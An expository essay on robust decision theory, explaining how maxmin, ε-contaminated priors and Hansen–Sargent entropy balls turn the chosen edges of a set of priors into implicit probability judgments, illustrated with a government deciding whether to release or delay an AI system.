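# How the Bounds of an Ambiguity Set or Scenario Range Encode Probability Judgments

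## What a set of priors is and how its edge decides a choice

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. In the standard approach, called Bayesian, the decision maker assigns a single probability to each thing that might happen, uses those probabilities to average the results of each option, and takes the option with the best average. Robust decision rules are alternatives for people who do not trust any single set of probabilities. They consider a collection of probability distributions and look for an option that performs acceptably under all of them. This appeals to a government worried about AI because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. But someone still has to decide which distributions go into the collection.

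### Priors, credences and sets of them

A prior is a probability distribution that a person holds over the possible states of the world before seeing the evidence in question. "Catastrophe 1%, no catastrophe 99%" is a prior over two states. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, and it can be a single number or a range. A minister's credence that a new AI system will cause a catastrophe might be 1%, or between 0.5% and 2%.

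Neither notion requires a repeatable experiment. Gilboa and Marinacci recount in their survey *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011) that probability had two meanings from its early days. It meant the frequency of an outcome in repeated trials, such as throws of dice, and also a degree of belief about matters that nobody could repeat. Blaise Pascal relied on degrees of belief when he argued that a pious life is worthwhile because salvation is infinitely better than anything a worldly life can offer. On Gilboa and Marinacci's reading, he did not need to know how probable God's existence was, only that the probability was above zero. This is an argument from a range of probabilities, and it depends on the lower edge of that range, because the worldly life can be the better choice if the range includes zero.

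Ranges also arise in everyday matters such as medical risk. Gilboa and Marinacci entered the medical details of John, an imaginary 70-year-old smoker, into five online calculators of heart-disease risk and got ten-year risks of 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%. To average them, John would need to know how much weight each calculator deserves, which he knows no better than the risk itself. He might more honestly say that he does not know where between 25% and 53% his risk lies.

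Economists call this ambiguity. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, distinguish it from risk, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known. Under ambiguity, the decision maker does not know what weights to give to rival probability models. An ambiguity set is the collection of priors or models that the decision maker treats as possible, and its bound separates these from the ones left out.

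A scenario range is looser than a set of priors. It lists the possible futures that an analysis is meant to cover, usually without probabilities. One can turn it into a set of priors by treating each scenario as a prior that gives that scenario probability one. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023), a finance paper on planning for the worst shock in a "stress set", makes this translation.

### The maxmin rule

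The best-known rule for choosing with a set of priors comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. They set it out in a working paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), which became a journal article, *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). They began with a thought experiment of Daniel Ellsberg's. Two urns hold 100 balls each, and each ball is red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, but you know nothing about the mix in urn B. You win $100 if you correctly bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns.

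People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single prior can explain this. If you prefer to bet on black from urn A, you must think black has less than a 50% chance in urn B. If you also prefer to bet on red from urn A, you must think the same of red. But the two chances in urn B have to add up to 100%, so they cannot both be below 50%.

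Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the person has too little information about urn B to form a prior, so she treats a set of priors as possible and judges each bet by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. (Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are.) She then takes the option whose lowest value is highest, which is where the name maxmin comes from. In symbols, if C is the set of priors and u measures how good an outcome is, the value of an option f is

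V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

and the rule is to choose the f with the largest V(f).

Suppose utility equals the dollar amount. Bets on urn A are worth $50. If the set for urn B covers every mix from no black balls to 100, a bet on either colour is worth $0, because some prior in the set makes it a sure loser. If the set runs only from 40 black balls to 60, a bet on either colour is worth $40. Both sets reproduce the preference for urn A, and the $40 difference in the value of a bet on urn B comes entirely from where each set stops.

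### Two decisions, a rule and a set

Anyone who uses a robust method has to choose a rule and the priors to apply it to. These two choices are easy to treat as one because much of the theory concerns the rule.

Maxmin is one of several rules for choosing with a set of priors. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs it with a unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every prior in the set. The unanimity rule often leaves two options unranked, while maxmin, applied to the same set, always ranks them. α-maxmin takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best expected values, with weight α on the worst. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts α-maxmin partly because it takes the ambiguity set directly as an input and needs no prior or penalty over the members of the set. Some other rules do need an additional input, such as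 the smooth model in Gilboa and Marinacci's survey, which requires probabilities over the priors themselves.

The theory behind maxmin determines which set to use only in a limited sense. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, she chooses as if she were applying maxmin to some set of priors that is closed (it includes its own edge) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). The two most important conditions are that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome must not reverse their ranking, and that mixing two equally good options must never produce something worse than either. If she is not indifferent between all options, only one such set fits her choices.

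That uniqueness holds only once we have fixed the rule. Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, shows this with another of Ellsberg's urns, which has 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Suppose one person applies maxmin to a set in which the chance of green runs from 1/6 to 1/2. She values a bet on green as if its chance were 1/6. A second person applies α-maxmin, with α at 3/4, to a set in which the chance of green runs from 0 to 2/3. She values the same bet at 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2/3, which is also 1/6. The two agree on every other bet as well, so you can't tell from their bets which of them has the much wider set and the less pessimistic rule.

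Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate the set by how little the person knows, but their model does not include her information. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) point out in *Attitude toward imprecise information* that nothing in the theory therefore supports reading the set as the distributions compatible with what she has learned. It may reflect her caution as much as her beliefs. The difficulty is worse for a policy analyst advising on a new choice. An economist can hope to recover a set from someone's existing choices, but the analyst has to write the set down in advance, and the theorem does not show how.

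### Release or delay

For example, a government may allow the release of an AI system or delay it. Delay reduces utility by 1 unit and removes the risk that the release will cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe reduces utility by 50 units. These numbers are invented, and a loss of 2 units is exactly twice as bad as a loss of 1.

Let p be the probability that release leads to catastrophe. The expected cost of release is 50 × p, and the cost of delay is 1 whatever p is. A government with a single prior delays if 50 × p is greater than 1, meaning p is greater than 2%. At a best estimate of 1%, release has an expected cost of 0.5, so the government goes ahead.

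Now suppose the government has a set of priors and follows the maxmin rule, which picks the option with the higher worst-case expected value. Delay still costs 1 under every prior, so its worst value is −1. Release is worst under the prior that makes catastrophe most likely. If that prior gives catastrophe a probability of p_max, the worst value of release is −50 × p_max. The government therefore delays when 50 × p_max is greater than 1, which means p_max is above 2%. It releases when p_max is below 2%, and the options tie at exactly 2%.

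| Catastrophe probabilities in the set | Worst expected cost of release | Choice under maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% only | 0.50 | Release |
| 0.5% to 1.9% | 0.95 | Release |
| 0.5% to 2.1% | 1.05 | Delay |
| 1% and 2.1%, with nothing between | 1.05 | Delay |

With the best estimate held at 1%, raising the top of the set from 1.9% to 2.1% reverses the decision, while removing the middle of the set changes nothing. As *Robust Asset-Liability Management* explains for its own problem, an expected value is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum over a convex set always occurs at the set's extreme points. Adding or removing mixtures in the interior therefore doesn't change the minimum.

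The consequences can be odd. If ninety-nine of one hundred priors put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 2.1%, maxmin recommends delay. If ninety-nine put it at 1.9% and one puts it at 0.1%, maxmin recommends release, although the simple average of the priors is now about 1.9% instead of about 0.1%. A scenario range gives an even blunter result. If "the release causes a catastrophe" is on the list of futures, the worst case is a certain catastrophe, release costs 50, and the government delays. If it is not on the list, release costs nothing in the worst case.

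A different rule would give the upper end of the set less weight. If the set runs from 0.5% to 2.1% and the government uses α-maxmin with α at 3/4, the cost of release is 3/4 × 1.05 + 1/4 × 0.25, or 0.85, and the government releases. The unanimity rule gives no verdict, since release is cheaper at one end of the set and delay is cheaper at the other. The choice of rule therefore matters, but a government that uses α-maxmin still needs to know where both ends of the set are.

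### Where the probability judgment goes

Maxmin was attractive because it requires no weights, so the government never has to say whether 0.5% is a better estimate than 2.1%. Does the government then avoid judging probabilities, or does it judge them when it chooses where the set ends?

Writers on the subject use different tests for whether a prior belongs in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler include priors that the person considers "possible". *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), which connects their work to robust optimisation, refers to distributions that the decision maker "deems plausible". Gilboa and Marinacci also discuss sets of probabilities consistent with objectively available information. If "possible" means only "not contradictory", then the set for an AI release runs from 0% to 100%, the worst-case cost of release is 50, and no release goes ahead unless delay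 costs at least that much. To get any other answer, the analyst has to leave some probabilities out. A natural reason for leaving out 60% is that it is "implausible", which sounds much like "unlikely to be right". But an analyst might also stop at 2.1% out of caution, convention or mathematical convenience.

The suspicion that bounds are probability judgments in disguise could mean at least three things, which need separate tests:

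- Bounds respond to evidence about likelihood. When analysts learn something that makes catastrophe more or less likely, they move the line.
- Bounds commit their author to a range of probabilities. An analyst who draws the line at 1.9% has to accept that the chance of catastrophe is no higher than 1.9%.
- Bounds commit their author to one probability. An analyst who draws the line at 1.9% has to accept some particular figure for the chance of catastrophe.

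A person can accept the claim about evidence and reject the other two. An engineer who thickens a beam after a bad test has responded to evidence about likelihood, but she may have no view about the probability of collapse. A person can also accept a range but refuse to give a single number, as John does when he places his risk between 25% and 53%.

The most demanding claim is that a bound commits its author to one probability, and the release decision supports it only superficially. A government that applies maxmin to a set with its top at 2.1% makes the same choice as one that simply believes the chance is 2.1%. Hansen and Sargent call the prior that plays this role the worst-case prior. They think it is worth inspecting, but they do not intend it as a confident statement of anyone's beliefs. It can change when beliefs do not. In one of their examples, a decision maker has to say which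 of two statistical models is correct, with no restriction on the priors. When both correct answers are equally valuable, the worst-case prior gives each model 50%. If the value of correctly picking the second model is halved, the worst-case prior gives 22% to the first and 78% to the second, on the same evidence.

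## Contaminated priors: how much doubt a model is granted

In the release example, the government's set of probabilities ended at 1.9% or 2.1%, with no explanation for either bound. One way to set such a bound is to start from a single best-guess prior, the reference model, and allow a fixed share of its probability to move elsewhere. Statisticians call the resulting set an ε-contamination class, where ε, the contamination fraction, is the share that can move.

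### From bad data to doubtful priors

The construction comes from Peter Huber's robust statistics, where it originally applied to data. A statistician who assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve might draw badly wrong conclusions because the assumption is slightly off. As *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) recounts, a robust statistician therefore considers every distribution of the form (1 − ε)L + εQ, where L is the assumed model and Q is any distribution. Taken literally, this describes data in which a share ε comes from another source, such as a faulty instrument. If 50 of 1,000 readings come from the faulty instrument, ε is 5%, and one could in principle find it by counting them.

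In 1973 Huber did the same thing to priors, according to the history in Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*. The class is now

Γ = {(1 − ε)π0 + εq : q in Q}

where π0 is the reference model, q is a "contamination", and Q is the collection of contaminations that the analyst allows. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, used the class for two purposes. They asked how far a posterior probability (a probability after seeing the evidence) can vary across the class, and they used the data to pick out one good prior from it. Neither purpose is maxmin, but maxmin needs a set of priors and this is an easy one to write down.

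When the class concerns a prior over a one-off event, there is no longer anything to count, so ε needs another interpretation. For Berger and Berliner it is the amount of error in π0 that is "deemed possible". Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, call it the amount of "probabilistic uncertainty" in π0. Sivaganesan later offers both readings, uncertainty or "error" in elicitation, the process of getting a prior from an expert by asking questions. The two can differ because an elicitation error arises in the interview, while uncertainty about whether the expert's model is right is partly about the world.

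### The range for a catastrophe

Suppose the reference model gives a catastrophe probability p0, and suppose Q contains every distribution. A contamination q can then give the catastrophe any probability from 0 to 1. A member of the class gives it (1 − ε)p0 plus ε times whatever q gives it, so the lowest value is (1 − ε)p0 and the highest is (1 − ε)p0 + ε. With p0 at 1%:

| ε | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
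|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.995% | 1.495% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 1.99% |
| 5% | 0.95% | 5.95% |
| 10% | 0.90% | 10.90% |

The range is always ε wide, but for an event with a reference probability of 1%, almost all of it lies above that value. At ε = 5%, the range extends from 0.05 percentage points below 1% to 4.95 points above it.

For a rare catastrophe, then, the ceiling is almost equal to ε. If engineers study the AI system for years and bring the reference probability down from 1% to one in a million, the ceiling falls only from 5.95% to 5.0001% with ε still at 5%. If the analyst instead cut ε to 0.5% and left the reference probability at 1%, the ceiling would fall to about 1.5%.

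The same problem arises in particle physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN, might destroy the Earth, and concludes that the upper bound on that risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. AI may be a less extreme case. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. If the reference probability is 10% and ε is 1%, the range runs from 9.9% to 10.9%, so the reference model matters a great deal.

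### What maxmin does with the class

Under any member of the class, the expected utility of an option f is (1 − ε) times its expected utility under π0, plus ε times its expected utility under q. The first part is the same for every member. Maxmin uses the lowest of these values, so we only have to find the worst q, which puts all of its probability on the state where f turns out worst. This gives

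V(f) = (1 − ε) E_π0[u(f)] + ε × (the utility of f in its worst state)

In other words, maxmin over this class is expected utility with probability ε set aside for the worst outcome. Release at ε = 5% costs 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 50, or 2.975, which is the same as 50 × 5.95%. Delay costs 1, so the government delays. (The choice flips at an ε just above 1%, as a later section works out.)

The formula is ordinary Bayesian choice at ε = 0 and becomes the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is based only on worst outcomes, at ε = 1. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, complain that Wald's rule is extremely pessimistic in every situation and takes no account of evidence about which states are plausible. A government that uses maxmin with ε at 5% applies that pessimism to 5% of its probability.

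The government acts as if it believed the chance of catastrophe was 5.95%, but only because delay costs the same in every state. Ellsberg's urn B shows what happens otherwise. A reference model of 50% for each colour, with ε at 20%, again produces a range of 40% to 60%. The rule assigns the free 20% to red when valuing a bet on black and to black when valuing a bet on red, so no single belief can explain both valuations.

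### Restricting the contamination

An unrestricted class includes contaminations that few people would defend, such as one that makes catastrophe certain. Watson and Holmes report that authors usually restrict Q to keep the class from being too big. A popular restriction is that distributions be unimodal, with one peak and a decline on either side. Berger and Berliner considered symmetric unimodal contaminations, and also contaminations that leave the whole mixture unimodal. Sivaganesan and Berger worked out the posterior ranges for unimodal contaminations, with and without symmetry.

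Such restrictions can have a large effect. Sivaganesan considers a child who scores 115 on an intelligence test. Scores scatter around a child's true ability with a standard deviation of 10, and the reference prior for ability is a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 15. If ε is 10% and every prior in the class has its peak and median at 100, the probability that her true ability is above 100 lies between 89% and 91%. Huber's formulas for unrestricted contamination give about 82% to 92% on the same numbers, so the restrictions remove about four-fifths of the range. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) restate and prove these formulas in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*.

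To restrict the shape of q, an analyst has to judge which scale of losses the restriction applies to. Requiring "one peak" restricts nothing when a catastrophe is a yes-or-no event, so she needs a scale of damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that damage runs from $1,000 to $10 trillion, that a catastrophe is anything above $1 trillion, and that q may never make a larger loss more likely than a smaller one. If she measures losses in dollars, the worst q allowed spreads its probability evenly over the scale, 90% of which lies above $1 trillion. With p0 at 1% and ε at 5%, the ceiling on the probability of catastrophe is 0.95% + 0.9 × 5%, or 5.45%. If she measures losses in powers of ten, only the last of the scale's ten steps is a catastrophe, and the ceiling falls to 0.95% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.45%.

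The two ceilings fall on opposite sides of 2%, the probability at which the government's choice changes. Assuming a unimodal distribution here is a judgment about how quickly the probability of damage falls as the damage grows. Someone who expects AI failures to be either trivial or enormous would reject that assumption on either scale.

Some restrictions require the analyst to specify a probability. Sivaganesan requires every prior to peak where π0 does and caps the height of the peak. He suggests setting the cap from an expert's upper limit on the probability of an interval around the peak, though the cap made little or no difference in his examples. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, require q to agree with π0 on the probabilities of chosen sets. If "catastrophe" is one of those sets, every prior in the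 class gives it a probability of exactly 1%, however large ε is.

Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, studies sets of priors that lie between a lower and an upper limit everywhere. One version allows every probability to range from half to double its value under the reference model, so a reference probability of 1% can range from 0.5% to 2%. Lavine shows that sets of this kind are contamination classes with q restricted, and in this one ε is 50%. For the same 1% reference probability, an ε of only 5% with no restriction on q gives a higher ceiling, 5.95%. Readers can therefore infer little from ε unless a report also states Q.

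### Where the number comes from

There is little advice on choosing ε. Sivaganesan sets it at 0.1 in his examples. Moreno and colleagues argue that people are less sure of the tails of a prior than of its body, and recommend starting with 0.1 in the body and rising to 0.4 in the tails. A 1% catastrophe is presumably in the tail. But their 0.4 applies when q is constrained by the reference model's probabilities for chosen sets. If q is unrestricted, the same 0.4 gives our catastrophe a ceiling of 40.6%.

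Lavine recommends, without giving a number, that the set contain almost all of the plausible priors and almost none of the implausible ones. This is sensible, but it leaves the analyst to judge which priors are plausible. When no single choice of limits is satisfactory, Lavine advises varying them to see whether the conclusion changes. For a rare catastrophe with unrestricted q, the conclusion changes almost one for one with ε.

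A more promising approach is to ask how often analyses like this one turn out to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the argument is sound", then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

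This has the same form as a contaminated prior. P(X | A) is the reference probability, P(not A) is ε, and P(X | not A) is the probability of catastrophe under q.

*Probing the Improbable* uses records of past error to estimate P(not A), the probability that an argument is unsound. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws, mostly rounding and transcription errors. A particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety argument had not allowed for the fact that nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth.

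These records give ε an empirical basis that "deemed possible" lacks. They do not settle its value, because someone still has to decide whether an AI safety case is more like a particle physics calculation or a hospital drug chart, where dose errors run at 1–2%. They also do not supply P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest term to estimate. In their main example, they take a reported catastrophe probability of one in a billion, put the chance of a flawed argument at one in a thousand, and suppose that the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance. The result is just over one in a million. Because maxmin with unrestricted q makes no judgment about P(X | not A), it sets that term to 1, and the result rises about a thousandfold, to just over one in a thousand.

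### Updating the range

Return to the range of 0.95% to 5.95%, and suppose that the AI system passes a test which it is half as likely to pass if release would lead to catastrophe. Bayes' rule turns a prior probability p into

0.5p / (0.5p + 1 − p)

Applied to the two ends, this gives 0.00475/0.99525, or about 0.48%, and 0.02975/0.97025, or about 3.07%. The reference probability falls from 1% to 0.50%.

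The evidence also changes ε. Al-Labadi and Evans give a formula that turns each contaminated prior into a contaminated posterior, with a new weight on the contamination that depends on how well q predicted the evidence. For the q that makes catastrophe certain, the weight drops from 5% to 2.6%, by the same arithmetic that lowers the probability of a hypothesis that has predicted badly.

Doubt about the original prior is a reason to update the whole original class by Bayes' rule, not to draw a new one after each test. Updated this way, the ceiling falls to about 0.006% after ten independent tests of the same strength. If an analyst instead updates only the reference model and draws a fresh 5% class around it, she gets a range of 0.48% to 5.48%, and her ceiling can never fall below 5% however many tests the system passes. To justify a fresh 5% each time, she would need some further doubt, for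 instance about whether the tests mean what she thinks they mean.

Bad news widens the range. If the system instead does something that is 20 times as likely when release would lead to catastrophe, the range becomes roughly 16% to 56%. Statisticians call it dilation when a posterior range is wider than the prior range, as *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) explains. Sivaganesan gives a similar example in which the reference prior is centred on zero and ε is 10%. For each observation, he takes the interval that has 95% posterior probability under the reference model and calculates how much that probability varies across the class. It ranges from 94.5% to 95.1% after an observation of 1, and from 86.1% to 96.3% after a more surprising observation of 3. Al-Labadi and Evans likewise find that the inferences they study are robust when the data agree with the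 reference prior but may not be when the two conflict. The choice of ε therefore matters most after a warning sign that was improbable under the reference model.

The bounds obey Bayes' rule, but that does not show that they came from a judgment of likelihood. Every member of the class is a probability distribution, including the ones at the edge, so each of them updates like one. If the analyst had picked the same ε by rolling dice, her bounds would still have moved from 0.95% and 5.95% to 0.48% and 3.07%. The calculation shows only how a bound, once chosen, should respond to evidence.

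Still, an analyst who accepts the betting prices implied by her range has committed herself to a range of probabilities, whatever her reasons for choosing ε. DeRobertis and Hartigan, in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, interpret a related kind of set, an interval of prior measures, as acceptance of a family of bets, and show that Bayes' theorem turns the prior interval into a similar posterior one. If we read our range the same way, the analyst will pay up to 0.95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the catastrophe happens, and will sell such a ticket for 5.95 cents or more. After the passed test, the prices are 0.48 and 3.07 cents.

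### Is ε only an error in eliciting the prior?

A defender of contaminated priors can reply that this reads too much into ε. Watson and Holmes quote Berger's premise that nobody can elicit a prior without error, especially in a finite amount of time. An analyst who sets ε at 5% is admitting that her 1% is rough. She does not believe in any particular alternative, least of all the q that makes catastrophe certain.

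If an expert says 1% when questioned one way and 3% when questioned another, a class centred on 1% needs an ε of about 2% to include both answers. This ε describes how much her answers vary, and we can measure it without any view about AI.

However, the unrestricted class is a strange way to represent this sort of error. An expert who says "1%" imprecisely could easily have meant 0.5%, but with ε at 5% the class has a lower bound of 0.95%. Including 0.5% would require raising ε to 50%, which would put the upper bound at 50.5%. Lavine's range of half to double seems to represent an imprecise answer much better. An analyst who leaves q unrestricted is instead guarding against the possibility that the reference model has missed a route to catastrophe. On that reading, ε is hard to distinguish from the probability that Ord and colleagues call P(not A).

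The other half of the reply still holds. An analyst can think there is a 5% chance that the safety case is flawed, and also that most flawed safety cases would do no harm. If she gives catastrophe a one in a thousand chance when the case is flawed, her own probability of catastrophe is about 0.96%. The maxmin rule uses 5.95% anyway. The difference of almost five percentage points reflects caution, and we would be wrong to report it as her belief.

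Anyone who adopts the elicitation reading also has to explain why ε is not larger. Two interviews that give 1% and 3% show that ε should be at least about 2%, but they don't rule out a larger value, because a third interview might give 8%. To stop at 5%, the analyst has to judge either that further questioning would not produce answers above 5.95% or that she can ignore any such answers. The first judgment is a prediction about what the expert would say, and it could be correct even if the expert knows nothing about AI.

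## Entropy balls: how far the truth may lie from a reference model

With an unrestricted contaminated prior, the reference model hardly affects the upper bound on the probability of a rare catastrophe. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead limit how far the whole distribution may lie from the reference model. They mostly study investors who distrust their own models of the economy, but the method works for any reference model, including one in which the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%.

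### Relative entropy and the ball

The measure of distance that Hansen and Sargent use most is relative entropy. For a reference model p and an alternative q, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s) )

where the sum runs over the possible states s. (KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, two statisticians.) The ratio q(s)/p(s) compares how well the two models predict state s, and the formula averages the logarithm of that ratio on the assumption that q is true. The result is zero when the models agree, and its unit is the nat. An entropy ball of radius η contains every q with KL(q‖p) no greater than η.

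For a yes-or-no event with reference probability p0, the formula becomes

q ln(q/p0) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p0))

With p0 at 1% and q at 2%, the relative entropy is 0.01386 − 0.00995, or about 0.0039 nats, so a ball needs a radius of at least 0.0039 to include a 2% chance of catastrophe. If the true chance were 2%, each release would add an average of 0.0039 nats of evidence against the 1% model. At that rate, it would take about 770 releases to reach odds of 20 to 1 against that model.

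| Radius η (nats) | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0039 | 0.26% | 2% |
| 0.041 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.144 | 0% | 10% |
| 1.61 | 0% | 50% |
| 4.61 | 0% | 100% |

A small entropy ball, unlike an unrestricted contaminated prior, includes probabilities well below the reference as well as above it. It therefore suits an expert whose "1%" could easily have meant 0.5%.

The reference model also matters more. A ball just large enough to reach 5% from a reference probability of 1% reaches only about 0.54% from a reference of one in a million. But the same radius allows larger proportional increases for smaller probabilities. A radius of 0.0039 doubles a risk of 1%, but it multiplies a risk of 0.1% almost fivefold and a risk of one in a million about 700 times. If an analyst chooses η because "doubling the risk seems about right", that η doubles the risk at only one reference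 probability.

An event with zero probability under the reference model has zero probability under every model in the ball, however large η is, because any q that gives it a positive probability has infinite relative entropy. Suppose engineers list three routes by which an AI system could cause a catastrophe, with probabilities that add up to 1%, and miss a fourth. Models in the ball can assign higher probabilities to the three known routes, so the total can rise to 5% or 10%. But they all give the fourth route zero probability, so a safeguard that works only against that route is worthless under every model in the ball, and maxmin will never recommend paying for it. A contaminated prior with ε at 5% allows the missing route a probability of up to 5%, provided the analyst has included a state for "something else".

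### Charging for distance instead of limiting it

Hansen and Sargent often replace the ball with a penalty. Instead of forbidding models beyond a radius, they let the worst case range over all models and charge it θ utility units for each nat of distance. A large θ makes departures expensive, so the result stays close to ordinary expected utility. The penalty version has a simple solution:

min over q of { E_q[u] + θ KL(q‖p) } = −θ ln E_p[exp(−u/θ)]

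The minimizing q assigns each state a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(−u/θ). This raises the probability of low-utility states.

In the release example, catastrophe has a utility of −50 and everything else 0. With θ at 44.7, the odds of catastrophe are multiplied by exp(50/44.7), or about 3.06, and go from 1 to 99 to 3.06 to 99. The worst-case probability is therefore 3%. The expected cost under that model is 1.5, and subtracting the penalty of 44.7 × 0.0132, or 0.59, leaves 0.91. The right-hand side of the identity, 44.7 × ln(1.0206), gives the same value.

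A ball of radius 0.0132 has the same worst case, 3%. Someone using the ball counts the full cost of 1.5 and delays, since delay costs 1. Someone using the penalty counts 0.91 and releases. QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* attributes a similar gap to an entropy "rebate". The two versions imply the same prices for small changes around a given plan, but they can rank whole plans differently. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* (Balter and Pelsser, 2015) points out that Hansen and Sargent make "a subtle switch" when they start from a bound and then work with a fixed penalty. The penalty applies to every alternative model instead of limiting the set, and Balter and Pelsser add that how to choose its size is not yet fully settled.

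The penalty version also makes the worst-case probability depend on the stakes. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 100 instead of 50, with θ still at 44.7, the worst-case probability would rise from 3% to 8.6%, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. So θ can't express a belief about how likely catastrophe is. Under the ball, the worst-case probability would stay at 3%.

### Doubt or dislike of risk?

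The right-hand side of the identity contains only the reference model p. It describes a government that fully believes the 1% figure but treats large losses as more than proportionally bad. With θ at 44.7, this government counts a loss of 50 as about 91 times as bad as a loss of 1, rather than the 50 times given by the utility numbers. This aversion to risk is added to any that the utility numbers already include. A government that doubts its model will make the same choices as one that trusts its model but has this extra aversion.

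Economists care about this because shares have earned so much more than safe bonds that investors seem implausibly afraid of risk. QuantEcon recounts that in 2000 Thomas Tallarini could fit the data only with a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50, or about 75 under a different model of consumption. Robert Lucas replied that nobody has found coefficients of 50 or 100 when studying how people diversify portfolios, choose insurance deductibles, demand extra pay for jobs with risky earnings or buy lottery tickets. Barillas and colleagues argued in 2009 that the large coefficient measures doubt about the model of consumption growth.

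Lucas's evidence helps because it comes from settings in which the odds are better understood. A person who is calm about insurance deductibles but very cautious about the economy's long-run growth probably distrusts the growth model. An analyst could similarly ask whether a government would pay for a study to check the 1% figure. The study could be worth a great deal to a government that doubts the figure, but one that fully believes it and simply dislikes large losses has no reason to pay for it. An analyst can't tell from the release decision alone whether the government's caution comes from doubt or from dislike of large losses, so a θ inferred from that decision can't be reported as a measure of doubt.

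### Setting the radius by what data could detect

Neither η nor θ has an obvious value. The most developed proposal for choosing them comes from Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*. Standard economic models assume that people know the true probabilities because they would eventually notice any error. Anderson and colleagues point out that this reasoning assumes an infinite history of observations. In practice, people have short records, and random shocks hide small mistakes in their models. They should therefore worry about the alternative models that their data could not reliably rule out.

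Suppose a statistician has a record of a given length and must decide whether the reference model or an alternative produced it. She picks the model under which the record was more likely. She can err by choosing the alternative when the reference is true, or the reverse. The detection error probability is the average of these two error rates. It is 50% when the data cannot distinguish the models and falls towards zero as the models become easier to tell apart. The analyst sets a threshold, say 10%, and keeps the alternatives whose detection error probability is at least that high.

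QuantEcon works through the calibration of Barillas and colleagues. The record is 235 quarters of American data from after the Second World War, and the threshold is 10%. In the reference model, consumption grows by about 0.50% a quarter plus a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The worst case at that threshold lowers the mean of the shock by 0.167 standard deviations, which cuts average growth to about 0.41% a quarter. The detection error probability for a shift of size w over T quarters is

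Φ(−|w|√T / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. With w at −0.167 and T at 235, this is 10%. The radius adds up the relative entropy of all future quarters, discounted by a factor of 0.995 per quarter, and comes to about 2.78 nats.

Although this change in growth is small, QuantEcon calculates that a consumer with this much doubt behaves as if her risk-aversion coefficient were 34. She would give up about 0.25% of her consumption to be rid of ordinary fluctuations, and about 8.7% to be rid of her doubts about the model.

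Detection errors have the advantage of meaning the same thing across models. Tallarini needed quite different risk-aversion coefficients for his two models of consumption. When QuantEcon measures doubt by detection error instead, both models match the asset data at almost the same level. But the 10% threshold doesn't follow from the statistics. On the same data, a threshold of 20% gives a radius of about 1.2 nats, and 5% gives about 4.6.

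Balter and Pelsser want the bound settled before anyone looks at the decision. As they describe it, Hansen and Sargent pick a penalty, work out the worst case for a particular problem, check its detection error, and start again with another penalty if the worst case is too easy to detect. Each problem therefore gets its own parameter. Balter and Pelsser instead imagine a test at a future date T years away. The analyst chooses a false alarm rate a (how often the test rejects a true reference model) and a miss rate b (how often it fails to accept a true alternative). She then includes every model whose yearly growth differs from the reference by at most k standard deviations, where

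k = (Φ⁻¹(1 − b) − Φ⁻¹(a)) / √T

With the conventional rates of 5% and 20%, k is 2.48/√T. Over 25 years, that allows average growth to be wrong by about half a standard deviation a year. The shift may also vary over time and with events, so alternatives can differ in shape from the reference model. Over the whole horizon, the radius is ½k²T, or 3.08 nats, whatever T is. This corresponds to a detection error probability of about 11%, close to the threshold in the consumption example.

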